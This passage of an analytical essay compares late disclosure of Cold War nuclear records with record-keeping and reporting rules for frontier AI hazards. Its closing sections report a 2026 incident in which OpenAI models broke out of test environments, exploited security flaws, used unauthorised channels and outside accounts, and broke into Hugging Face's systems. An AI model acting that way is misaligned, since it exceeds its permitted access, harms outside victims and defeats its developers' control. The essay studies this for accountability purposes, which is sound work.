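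To check the method, the researchers compared their results for 51 Nevada tests with the National Cancer Institute's county figures. For bombs exploded on towers, 59 percent of their estimates were within a factor of two of the institute's, and 97 percent were within a factor of ten. The correlation was only 0.50, so the model reproduced the general pattern much better than the amount in any one county.

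For bombs exploded in the air, the standard assumption about particle sizes gave results about forty times too low on average. The researchers got excellent agreement with the institute's figures by choosing a wider spread of sizes to fit them, so this agreement supports the model less strongly than the tower results do. The institute's figures are also estimates from sticky film rather than measurements of iodine.

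Philippe and colleagues estimated radioactivity on the ground but did not calculate doses or cancers, so their map does not show whether fallout harmed people in the states it reached. It does show where researchers should make those calculations, most obviously in New Mexico, where Trinity left some of the heaviest deposits.

Secrecy was a minor obstacle to the 2023 national study of the bomb tests, which outsiders were able to do on their own using public information. The government still has not published which nuclear material each bomb used, so the researchers assumed plutonium for all of them, which they thought would change the results by less than about 10 percent. Better weather data made far more difference to their work. Hanford's analysts, by contrast, could not have calculated the iodine releases properly without the plant's secret logs.

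### French Polynesia

France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over its Pacific territory of French Polynesia from 1966 to 1974, and its atomic energy commission produced the official estimates of the islanders' radiation doses. In 2013 the government declassified military files on the tests. Philippe and journalists from Disclose, a French investigative newsroom, used those files to recalculate the doses and reported in 2021 that the official figures for some tests were too low by a factor of two to ten. This mattered to former residents because France considers dose when deciding compensation claims.

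Hanford's neighbours had an independent panel that DOE agreed to obey, with a federal budget and access to classified papers, while the critics in French Polynesia relied on what the state had already released. They could still repeat the official calculation and dispute its assumptions, because the files contained measurements from the time of the tests. A weather model of the kind Philippe and colleagues later used for American fallout also agreed well with the declassified French data.

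Higher doses do not by themselves show how many people became ill. *Assessment of Differentiated Thyroid Carcinomas in French Polynesia After Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* covers most thyroid cancers diagnosed in the territory since 1983, but its researchers warned that the study had very little power to detect an effect because the thyroid doses were so low. They also could not obtain data from the territory's cancer registry for the second phase, so they used cases from hospitals and private specialists, and thought they had probably missed only a few.

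## What late disclosure corrected, and what it could not

Better estimates of past exposure help the people exposed only if a government, a court or a doctor acts on them. By the time outsiders could read the records, many of those people had died, most of the iodine had decayed and the reactors were running. Late disclosure contributed most to the historical record. It had mixed effects on safety rules, compensation, medical care and public trust, and it was least useful to people who wanted a court to hold officials responsible.

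### The factual record

Until the records became public in 1986, farmers near Hanford had no way to learn that the plant had released hundreds of thousands of curies of iodine-131.

According to *Openness in Government*, the Department of Energy's chapter in the Clinton administration's 1997 reply to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), the committee sent more than 1 million pages to the National Archives and agencies added more than 5 million. Officials had to declassify only about 7,000 documents for the online part of the collection, so much of the improvement in the record came from searching for documents.

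ACHRE found three groups of people whom secrecy had denied a chance to seek redress. It knew who the eighteen plutonium patients were, but neither the committee nor the government could identify any of the 52 people in the other two groups, because nobody had kept their names.

### Safety rules

In 1983, after a local newspaper's FOIA request, DOE released an internal report on mercury losses from its Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee. DOE maintained that the Atomic Energy Act exempted the plant from federal hazardous waste law. Two environmental groups sued, and in 1984 a federal judge ruled in *LEAF v. Hodel* that the law applied. The losses were twenty to thirty years old, but the mercury was still in the creek and the plant was still producing waste, so the ruling could reduce a continuing hazard. The report provided facts, but to act on them the groups needed a lawsuit and a law that Congress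 had passed in 1976.

ACHRE's eighteen recommendations were a broader attempt to change the rules. In its full reply, the Department of Energy's *Building Public Trust*, the administration states that it adopted most of them, went further on a few and rejected a few.

| Recommendation | Subject | Response in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Payment to wronged or injured subjects | Accepted, through the existing claims process |
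| 3 | Personal apologies | Mostly declined; the administration thought the president's general apology of October 1995 was enough for most subjects |
| 4 | Notifying subjects who could benefit from medical follow-up | Accepted, and extended to subjects who asked or might be owed money |
| 5 | Compensation for other exposed communities | Deferred until health studies were complete |
| 6 | Up-to-date risk tables for veterans' claims | Accepted |
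| 7 | Easier terms for uranium miners | Accepted in part, through a proposed bill |
| 8 | Care for Marshall Islanders exposed to fallout | Continued, but not extended to more atolls |
| 9–11 | Ethics training, hospital review boards, public debate | Accepted; a new bioethics commission would consider most reforms |
| 12 | Protecting military volunteers | Accepted; officers could no longer help select volunteers |
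| 13 | Oversight and penalties | Agencies to improve oversight; new penalties left to Congress |
| 14 | A compensation system for people injured in future research | Declined |
| 15 | Secret research on people | Mostly accepted, but without an outside panel |
| 16 | Secret releases into the environment | Better records accepted, outside panel declined |
| 17 | Public access to records | Accepted, except for keeping every notice of a record's destruction |
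| 18 | CIA files | Accepted; the National Archives was reviewing the agency's record-keeping |

The new limits on secret research with human subjects addressed what had gone wrong in the 1940s. Researchers would always have to obtain consent, tell subjects that the project was classified, and keep permanent records. They would also have to name the sponsoring agency, except in some studies with minimal risk. Each year, every agency would disclose how many secret projects it had and how many people took part.

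ACHRE had wanted an outside panel to approve each project. The administration instead proposed adding a non-governmental member to the agency's own review board. Any board member who objected could appeal to the head of the agency and, if necessary, to the president's science adviser. The outside member could therefore force senior officials to consider a project, but those officials would still make the decision. Most of these changes also depended on agencies revising their joint regulations, and the president had only directed them to propose the revisions.

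The Department of Energy argued that an outside panel on secret environmental releases would add bureaucracy and could not match the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s ability to enforce the law. That may be true, but enforcement was only part of ACHRE's concern. ACHRE had found that the EPA kept no records of its secret reviews, so nobody could check them later. The EPA agreed to start a permanent file.

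New rules could not undo some decisions. The unpublished update of WASH-740 became public in 1973 and helped produce a better study of reactor risk, but by then companies had built or started building many large reactors that relied on emergency cooling.

### Compensation for the plutonium patients

Declassified records led most directly to payment in the plutonium case. Under the secrecy rule recommended by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, the families did not have to prove an injury, but they did need evidence of why officials had hidden the injections. AEC memoranda from 1947, declassified during the inquiry, provided that evidence.

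Nearly all the patients whom doctors had injected with plutonium or uranium were dead by the time the government settled with their families. In November 1996 it announced settlements totalling $4.8 million for the families of twelve patients. By 1997, according to the Department of Energy, it had settled with all sixteen families of plutonium patients that had come forward.

### The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act

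Most payments have come through a law that does not require evidence about an individual's dose. Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) in 1990 to pay people who had become ill after weapons tests or uranium mining. Claimants must show that they have a listed disease and were in a listed place or job for long enough. They do not have to prove that radiation caused the illness, as Silversmith, a reporter for the Indigenous news service ICT, notes in a guide to the programme. As a result, RECA pays some people whom radiation did not harm and excludes others who lived just outside a boundary.

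The original law paid $50,000 to "downwinders", who had lived in areas exposed to fallout, $75,000 to test participants, and $100,000 to miners. Miners had to meet much stricter terms. A non-smoker with lung cancer had to show 200 "working level months" of exposure to radon, and a smoker 300 to 500. (A working level month is about 170 hours in air with a standard concentration of radon's decay products.) Many mines had no reliable measurements, so miners could lose claims because the government had failed to monitor the air. Congress reduced the threshold to 40 working level months in 2000, and two years later let miners qualify with a year's work instead, much as ACHRE had suggested.

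The Senate voted 69 to 30 in March 2024 to extend and widen RECA, but the House did not take up the bill, and RECA expired in June. Stone (2025), in a law review post, describes how this left affected communities without redress. Cost was a major obstacle. Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025) reports that the Congressional Budget Office had estimated the cost of an earlier version at $147.1 billion over ten years. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri got a version estimated at $49.5 billion into the tax and spending law of July 2025. Kimball's *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims* (2025) reports that the Senate passed that law 51 to 50. Because the vote was on the whole package, it is weak evidence of how many senators supported the compensation.

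The revived law has four groups of claimants, all of whom must have had a listed illness:

| Group | Main condition | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Downwinders | Usually a year in an affected area during atmospheric testing; New Mexico now included | $100,000 |
| Test participants | Took part on site in an atmospheric test | $100,000 |
| Uranium workers | Worked in mining, milling, ore transport, core drilling or clean-up between 1942 and 1990 | $100,000 |
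| People near Manhattan Project waste | Two years living, working or attending school in listed areas of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky or Alaska | Usually $50,000; $25,000 to surviving relatives |

The U.S. Congress's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2025) also covers people who were downwind throughout July 1962, when several tests took place. A clinic's page on the federal screening programme, *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program (RESEP)*, lists 31 December 2027 as the deadline for new claims and 31 December 2028 as the end of the trust fund.

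By 17 November 2026 the Justice Department (2026) had received more than 67,000 claims since RECA's revival and approved more than 14,000, worth over $1 billion. Its earlier table, *Awards to Date as of 07/27/2026* (2026), lists 7,770 approvals and five denials. Officials therefore approved about 6,200 claims in sixteen weeks. At that pace, the remaining claims, roughly 53,000, would take until the middle of 2029, after the trust fund is due to end, even if nobody else applied. Before the revival, RECA had paid 27,315 downwinders $1.37 billion and turned down 5,311. The new denial rate may rise, because staff often approve the simplest claims first. Legis1, a legislative news site less reliable than the official tables, put all awards since 1990 at more than $3.3 billion in August 2026.

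Declassified records were only one cause of these payments. AEC files made public in 1979 showed how officials had discussed fallout. Congress acted in 1990 partly because of those files, but also because of a 1979 study of leukaemia among children in Utah, years of campaigning and the failure of a major lawsuit. For 2025, the Native News Online account credits strong advocacy by the Navajo Nation Council. St. Louis had a persistent local group, Just Moms STL, and Hawley's support. In 2023 reporters had also used thousands of pages of government records, many obtained under FOIA, to show how long officials had known about the city's waste. Campaigners could use the records as evidence, but they also needed a senator with enough influence to change the law.

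Political influence also left gaps in the compensation law. Congress included 21 ZIP codes around St. Louis but left out one across the river in Illinois, where a factory had processed uranium and thorium (KCUR, 2025). CBS News' *Colorado Congresswoman introduces legislation to update Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* describes a 2026 bill that would add 57 areas in Colorado, including places near the Rocky Flats plutonium plant. The Office of Rep. James Moylan (2026), who represents Guam and sponsors the bill, argues that the law still excludes exposed communities.

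Eligible people also have to hear about the law. Cold War Patriots (2026), a group that helps former nuclear workers with claims, found that only 211 uranium workers had applied by mid-January 2026, though it had expected thousands. The official table for July shows 1,347.

### The nuclear weapons workers' law

RECA did not cover most people who had worked inside the weapons plants. In 2000 Congress passed the Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation Program Act, which pays $150,000 and medical costs to workers with radiation-related cancer and certain lung diseases. In 2004 Congress added a second part, which pays contractors' employees up to $250,000 more for illness caused by toxic substances. By the early 2020s the Labor Department had paid more than $20 billion under the two parts.

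For most cancer claims, government scientists estimate the worker's dose and then the probability that radiation caused the cancer:

probability of causation = added risk / (added risk + ordinary risk).

The worker qualifies if the probability that radiation caused the illness could be at least 50 percent, using the upper end of a 99 percent range. Suppose a worker had an ordinary risk of 4 in 100, and the best estimate is that radiation added 1 in 100. The probability is then 1/5, or 20 percent. But if the upper end of the range for the added risk is 5 in 100, the probability used is 5/9, or 56 percent, and the government pays.

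Missing records can therefore help a claimant by widening the range. When scientists cannot estimate doses accurately enough, the government can also admit a whole class of workers, who then only need to have one of 22 listed cancers and, usually, to have worked at the site for 250 days. ACHRE's scheme for people injured in experiments instead counted missing records against the claimant.

Records also helped to win this law. The 1989 Senate staff study had used formerly secret papers on plutonium particles at Hanford. But medical studies of weapons workers, pressure from unions and members of Congress, and 1999 newspaper reports about contaminated uranium at a plant in Paducah, Kentucky, influenced the decision more directly.

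DOE has continued to fight claims under a separate Washington State law, which since 2018 has presumed that certain illnesses in Hanford workers came from their jobs. IBTimes UK's *US Spent Nearly $12M Fighting Compensation Claims From Workers Sickened* reports that 102 workers filed new claims between 2023 and mid-2026. DOE recommended approving none of them. The state approved 75 percent, and DOE appealed all but seven of those decisions. Workers won nearly nine in ten cases in which DOE had challenged an approval since 2018. At least one of them, Lonnie Rouse, had already received federal approval for benefits in 2010. This record suggests that DOE was contesting many sound claims, not only doubtful ones. About half of the workers with approved claims still under appeal had died.

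### Medical care

During and after the Second World War, Navy doctors put radium up submariners' noses to shrink tissue that caused ear trouble. In April 1996 officials found a log book naming men who had received the treatment in a 1945–46 experiment. According to the Department of Energy, the Defense and Veterans Affairs departments used the book to start tracing other patients. The administration proposed giving treated veterans access to a health programme, and Congress authorised care for related head and neck cancers in 1998. Doctors could still help fifty years later because such cancers can take decades to appear.

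The log book came to light because officials found it, not because anyone declassified it. In the experiments it had reviewed, ACHRE found no subjects who needed medical follow-up to protect their health. Many subjects and families disagreed at a workshop in February 1996. Some thought the government owed follow-up to everyone it had wronged, and did not trust it to decide who was at risk.

Disclosure in 1986 came decades too late to protect Hanford's children from iodine-131. Because the isotope decays quickly, parents could have prevented much of the exposure by keeping fresh milk from their children for a few weeks after each large release. After the disclosure, doctors could examine those children, by then adults, for thyroid disease, but that would find damage rather than prevent it.

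### Why the courts rarely helped

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence. It exempts "discretionary functions", choices that the law leaves to officials' judgement, even if they abuse that discretion. The plaintiffs in the largest fallout case, *Allen v. United States*, lost because of this exemption.

Nearly 1,200 plaintiffs blamed the Nevada tests for deaths and illnesses. Judge Bruce Jenkins tried 24 sample claims and found for the plaintiffs in fewer than half of them. He ruled in 1984 that officials had negligently failed to monitor the fallout properly and warn people about it. Jenkins accepted that the decision to test bombs was immune from suit, but thought officials still had to carry it out with care.

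The appeals court reversed his ruling in 1987. It held that deciding how much to monitor, and what to tell the public, also involved policy judgements. Judge Monroe McKay agreed reluctantly, remarking that the old rule that the king could do no wrong still applied to all but trivial matters. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1988, and the plaintiffs turned to Congress.

Under this reading of the law, declassified records could even help the government. A memorandum showing that officials had weighed the need to warn the public against the risk of alarming it, and decided to say nothing, might shock a historian, but it was also evidence that they had exercised discretion.

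In other cases the government could withhold the evidence altogether. On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber on a flight to test secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the thirteen men aboard. The widows of three civilian engineers who died, Albert Palya, Robert Reynolds and William Brauner, sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the survivors' statements. The Air Force refused, and its chief legal officer swore that releasing the material would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment.

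The trial judge offered to read the papers in private. When the government refused, he treated its negligence as established and awarded the widows $225,000. An appeals court upheld the award. In March 1953 the Supreme Court, without reading the report, reversed that decision by six votes to three in *United States v. Reynolds*.

The Court set out the procedure judges still use for the "state secrets privilege". A department head must personally consider the matter and then formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides whether the circumstances justify the claim, and examines it more closely if the other side badly needs the evidence. But if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would reveal military secrets, the judge should not insist on seeing the document, even in private. The justices suggested that the widows question the surviving crew instead. The widows settled for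 $170,000, about three-quarters of the original award.

The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s. In 2000 Palya's daughter, Judith Loether, found a copy for sale on the internet. The report attributed the crash to an engine fire and noted that the Air Force had not installed heat shields its own orders required. It did not describe how the secret equipment worked.

The families asked the Supreme Court in 2003 to correct its decision, and it refused without comment. They then sued in a lower court, arguing that the government had won by fraud. In September 2005 the appeals court rejected that claim in *Herring v. United States*. To reopen a settlement that old, the families had to show that an officer of the court had intentionally deceived the judges. The court thought the Air Force's statements were not false, because they could reasonably mean that the report would reveal details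 of the B-29 itself and not only of the secret equipment. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2006.

The appeals judges were reasonably concerned about finality, since old cases would never end if every declassified file reopened them. It is also hard to judge fifty years later which details might have mattered in 1950. But the Soviet Union had already built a close copy of the B-29 by then, which makes the danger look slight. More importantly, a judge who had read the report in 1950 could have tested the claim at once. The Court removed that check in 1953, and the families could not restore it in 2005 because the standard for proving fraud was so high.

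Hanford's neighbours did better because they sued the contractors, DuPont and General Electric, rather than the government. Many filed claims after DOE had opened the records of iodine releases and conceded in 1990 that the doses could have made people ill. In 2005 a jury considered six test cases and awarded two people with thyroid cancer a total of more than $500,000. The appeals court upheld both awards in 2008, and lawyers settled the last of the other claims in 2015. The government paid because it had promised to cover the contractors' costs. People affected by the Nevada tests could not sue the contractors, because in 1984 Congress had made the government the defendant in their place, which extended the government's immunity to the contractors' work.

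### Public trust

By December 1996, DOE had answered more than 20,000 requests for information about the experiments and researched 3,000 individual cases. The number of requests suggests that people thought they could get an answer, but it is weak evidence that they trusted the department, because it held the records and they had nobody else to ask.

The hostile reaction to the Hanford Thyroid Disease Study shows how hard it was to regain residents' trust. Openness allowed outsiders to find a real fault in the study's statistics, which helped the science but did not reassure anyone about the next federal study.

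### How the length of the delay mattered

| Case | Event | Release | Lag in years | What people could still change | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASH-740 update | 1965 | 1973 | 8 | Future licences and studies | A new risk study; existing plants stayed |
| Nevada fallout files | 1951–62 | 1979 | 17–28 | Compensation | *Allen* failed; Congress passed RECA |
| Y-12 mercury losses | 1950s and early 1960s | 1983 | 20–30 | Clean-up and waste rules | The 1984 ruling, then clean-up |
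| Hanford iodine releases | 1944–47 | 1986 | 39–42 | The record and legal claims | Dose studies, two jury awards and settlements |
| Hanford plutonium particles | 1948 | 1989 | 41 | Workers' care and compensation | The law of 2000, with other causes |
| Memorandum hiding human experiments | 1947 | 1994 | 47 | Apologies, payments and research rules | Sixteen settlements; the 1997 limits |
| Navy radium log book | 1945–46 | 1996 | 50 | Screening and treatment | Veterans' care from 1998 |
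| B-29 accident report | 1948 | By 2000 | Up to 52 | In principle, the settlement | Nothing in law |

After late disclosure, people could still act on lasting hazards, such as mercury in a creek, and on rules for future cases. They could not give a dead patient the chance to refuse an injection, treat a child at the time of exposure, or choose again whether to build a reactor. The number of years mattered less than whether the decision was still open. Even three months would have been too long for contaminated milk, and an eight-year delay was long enough for companies to order a generation of reactors, but a thirty-year delay still left time to clean up mercury.

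Hazards at a nuclear plant can sometimes be corrected after it is built. The owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island agreed to abandon the completed plant in 1989, after local governments had refused to take part in evacuation plans. Giving it up cost billions of dollars, and its opponents had not needed a declassified document. Regulators also made companies modify existing reactors after Three Mile Island.

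Disclosure can also sometimes make informed consent possible again. The three survivors of the plutonium experiments whom the AEC's laboratory traced in 1973 could have made an informed choice about the follow-up tests if officials had told them the truth. Officials denied two of them that choice by deciding to deceive them again.

The government also did not always change rules that it could change. The outside panel that ACHRE proposed would have been as useful in 1997 as in 1947, but the administration turned it down. Any later Congress or Supreme Court could revise the *Reynolds* procedure, which is also a general rule, but the release of the report did not lead them to do so.

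### Whether late review deters officials

Late review might still do some good if officials behave better because they expect historians to read their files. Officials in 1947 did worry about exposure. That April, Colonel Haywood wrote his memorandum on secrecy and the AEC's general manager set conditions for research on patients. Concern about lawsuits and publicity may have encouraged both decisions. An agency also outlasts any one official, and its lawyers may remember a damaging scandal when a later programme comes up for approval.

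The evidence against a deterrent effect is stronger. Most of the delays in the table were longer than a career. An official who discounted the future at 5 percent a year would treat a penalty 47 years away as about a tenth of its size (1/1.05^47 ≈ 0.1), and would have good reason to expect no personal penalty. ACHRE did not apportion blame among those responsible for the plutonium injections. The government paid the families, and immunity protected it in *Allen*.

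Fear of later readers can also make officials keep worse records. The five men who settled the plutonium limit in January 1950 took no minutes, and Richard Helms had the CIA's MKULTRA files destroyed in 1973. Both actions made later review harder, though neither proves that avoiding it was the motive. The 1997 requirement for permanent records of secret human research was a sensible response, but the administration would not extend it to notices that other files had been destroyed.

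The Department of Energy declined to set up a compensation system for future subjects, arguing that the possibility of a lawsuit already gave researchers "a powerful incentive" to take care. That argument is plausible for an open hospital study but much less so for secret research, where subjects may not know enough to sue and the government can claim immunity or withhold the evidence.

Deterrence is hard to test directly. No known American programme since the 1970s has repeated the plutonium injections, but federal research rules, a more critical press and changed medical habits could explain that equally well. An undiscovered programme would also be missing from the evidence.

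Exposing a problem is more likely to influence the responsible officials while they are still in their jobs. The Department of Energy (DOE) used to reimburse contractors' legal costs in disputes with whistleblowers, even when the contractor had lost. From 1995 it restricted these payments in new contracts, and in December 1997 it proposed making the restriction a regulation. Its spending on such cases fell from $1.23 million in 1995 to about $856,000 in 1997. DOE linked the fall to its new contract terms, but three years of spending figures are not enough to establish whether contractors retaliated less often or DOE simply paid fewer of their bills. Similarly, the annual count of secret human research projects reveals little about any one project, but it lets Congress and the press ask about a sudden increase within a year.

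## What this implies for records of AI hazards

Companies that build the most capable AI systems now hold the kind of records that outsiders once sought from the AEC. They test their own models for dangerous abilities, investigate their own accidents and largely decide what to publish. Since 2024 the European Union and three American states have passed laws requiring them to keep some of these records and report some incidents. But the state laws let governments keep incident reports confidential indefinitely, and several records that a later inquiry would need have no retention period.

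### Records a later reviewer would need

Developers test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computers or escape its operators' control. A published score is of little use to a reviewer without the tasks, the model's answers and the harness, which is the software that runs the model and supplies its tools during a test. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a post on Dubach's personal site, gives an example from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during security tests. A harness involved in the incident had a point of access that the standard version of the benchmark lacks, so a reviewer who reran the standard version would have been testing something different.

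Activity logs list what a model did and when, and training records can help explain why it learned to do it. An incident report gives the company's own account, so a reviewer would also want messages from staff who disagreed with it. Friedell's and Young's objections stayed in the files, which is how historians know that experts inside the plutonium programme saw no security reason to hide CH-3607.

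The model itself may be the most valuable record. It consists mainly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If a developer keeps the weights and original harness of a model from 2026, a reviewer in 2040 with suitable computers could repeat an old test or try one that nobody had thought of at the time. Historians of the nuclear programme had nothing comparable, since they could not go back and measure the iodine in Hanford's milk in 1945.

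AI developers hold nearly all the records of AI hazards. Cloud companies, outside testers and the victims of an incident may have some of them, and government agencies have whatever developers send them.

### How long developers must keep them

California enacted its frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as sharing one template. They cover "frontier" models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

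AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all require large developers to publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risk, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. Developers may redact these documents, but must then keep the unredacted information for five years. This duty covers only what a developer removed from a published document, so it does not extend to raw test results that were never included in one.

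According to the National Law Review, an earlier version of New York's rules would have required developers to keep unredacted safety protocols for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. For a model in use for four years, that would have meant nine years instead of five.

Illinois applies the longer formula to reports by the outside auditors that large developers must hire from 2028. But the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, and excludes access for research, development or evaluation, so it is unclear how long a developer must keep an audit report on a model it uses only internally. This gap could matter, because OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face break-in mainly to an internal research model.

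The EU requires some records to be kept for longer. Under *Article 18* of the EU AI Act, providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or built into regulated products, must keep their technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market. They must also keep automatic logs for at least six months, according to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

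Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can instead follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted under the chairmanship of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. The code is voluntary, and developers may comply with the underlying law in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Under its ninth commitment, signatories agree to report serious incidents. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, they must submit a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They also agree to keep the related documentation for at least five years.

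That commitment is useful only if the evidence still exists when someone notices the incident. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission wants providers to record relevant information continuously, before anything goes wrong, because signs of a developing incident are often scattered and easily overwritten.

| Record | Main holder | Minimum retention |
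|---|---|---|
| Text redacted from published safety documents | Developer | 5 years in the three states |
| Raw test results | Developer or outside tester | No general period in the state laws |
| Incident reports | Developer and government agency | 5 years under the EU code; the states' reporting rules set no period |
| Audit reports | Developer | In Illinois, while a model is deployed plus 5 years |
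| Staff warnings | Developer, or an official who receives one | No period in California's law |
| Activity logs | Developer, cloud company or victim | 6 months for high-risk systems in the EU |
| Technical documentation | Developer | 10 years for high-risk systems in the EU |
| Model weights | Developer | None of these retention rules covers them |

A company may keep its records longer than these minimum periods, but it may also delete most of them the day the period ends. An inquiry that began in the sixth year would depend on what the company had chosen to save.

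### Freedom of information and trade secrets

FOIA covers records held by federal agencies. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that data from a federally funded diabetes study were not agency records, because private researchers held them and no agency had obtained them. An AI company's files are even less likely to qualify, since the government has often not paid for the work. Hanford's contractors were also private companies, but they ran a government plant, and DOE later had the production logs and could release them.

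If a company gives a federal agency its test results, the agency may be able to withhold them from requesters under FOIA's exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a newspaper had asked for food-stamp sales at individual shops. Lower courts had generally required evidence that release would cause substantial competitive harm, but the Court dropped that requirement. Commercial information can now qualify if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private, at least when the government has promised to do the same. Test results showing that a model helps attackers would probably meet this standard, even if no competitor could profit from them.

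Developers must send their incident reports to state agencies, which FOIA does not cover. State public-records laws would normally cover these reports, but all three states exempt them, along with developers' assessments of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. California and Illinois also exempt employees' warnings to officials, and Illinois exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers that reach the state.

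These exemptions, like the secrecy of Restricted Data, have no end date. In California and Illinois, only staff with a "specific need to know" can read reports on internal use, much as Cold War agencies restricted classified papers. Officials can pass incident reports to other parts of government, and must publish anonymised summaries each year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Few companies build frontier models, so a summary may have to be very vague to avoid identifying one of them.

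Article 78 of the EU AI Act, which took effect in August 2026, also requires authorities to respect companies' trade secrets, including source code. It refers to exceptions in the EU's trade secrets directive, one of which protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Since the same month, the Commission has been able to require developers of general-purpose models to provide information and access to their models. It can therefore investigate without waiting for a company to volunteer its files, although outsiders may not see what it finds.

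### What a lawsuit can open

A lawsuit can obtain company records that a FOIA request cannot. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, a judge can order a company to hand over private records and stop deleting them.

The *New York Times* sought ChatGPT logs through discovery in its copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to erase. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. In November the judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that this would invade users' privacy, but a higher judge upheld the order in January 2026.

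The case was about copying, but the same procedure could preserve evidence of a hazard. It is much less useful for a general inquiry, because someone must first have a legal claim and enough evidence to start a suit, and what they obtain usually goes to their lawyers under a confidentiality order. Many suits also settle before the evidence comes out in court. A private company, however, cannot claim the state secrets privilege that defeated the widows in *Reynolds*. Only the government can, and it might try to in a case about a model built for the military.

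### The Hugging Face break-in

The intrusion took place over the weekend of 11 July 2026. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and had already told law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI announced five days later that its own models had done it.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | Days since 11 July |
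|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reported an attack by an autonomous AI agent | 5 |
| 21 July | OpenAI identified its models as the attackers | 10 |
| By 29 July | Hugging Face published a technical account | At most 18 |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its full technical report | 46 |

The August report also disclosed that OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had been exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments before the attack, and that OpenAI had failed to act. The lag for those events was therefore longer than 46 days. Disclosing them was probably more important for preventing a repetition, because they happened when OpenAI could still have stopped the attack.

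Even so, 46 days is much shorter than the eight years the WASH-740 update took to come out. One reason is that Hugging Face had its own evidence. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) states that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion. Fortune (2026) discussed Hugging Face's technical account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's full report. Hanford's neighbours had no record of the iodine passing over their farms, so they could not publish first.

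An incident that stays inside a developer's own systems has no outside victim to report it. This case cannot show how quickly OpenAI would have disclosed such an incident. Estimates of disclosure lag based on known incidents also tend to be too short, because they leave out incidents that are still secret.

OpenAI used advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what had happened. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, assessed the incident separately, and METR published its findings on the same day as OpenAI's report. The two groups could do this within weeks because OpenAI let them see evidence, whereas ACHRE had a presidential order telling agencies to hand over their files.

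Both companies' accounts changed as they learned more. In July OpenAI blamed a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. It later identified an internal research model as the main cause. According to Dubach, OpenAI also added that its models had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. He argues that such changes do not mean public reporting failed, provided the companies date their corrections so readers can see what the companies knew at each stage. A later reviewer should therefore collect the earlier versions of each account as well as the final one.

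California's law probably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. The law defines a "critical safety incident" in four ways. The first three require death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Nothing OpenAI or Hugging Face disclosed suggests harm on that scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's models did communicate through unauthorised channels, but lawyers could dispute whether they deceived OpenAI, what the test was designed to provoke and how much the risk had grown.

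An earlier New York bill had a broader definition that included a model acting without a user's request, if this showed a greater risk of critical harm. That definition would have been easier to apply to the break-in. New York's final law uses California's narrower definition but shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours.

Even if the law applied, it would have required very little detail. California's reporting form requires the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether the incident involved internal use. The state would have kept the report confidential. The public learned far more from what the two companies chose to publish than it would have through the law.

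### How far the Cold War comparison holds

The AEC promoted nuclear power while judging its dangers, and AI developers are in a similar position. Under the state laws, a company writes its own risk framework, sets the thresholds for dangerous abilities and assesses its models against them. It also gains from releasing those models. An honest company can still make mistakes in these conditions, as OpenAI did when it failed to act on warnings it already had.

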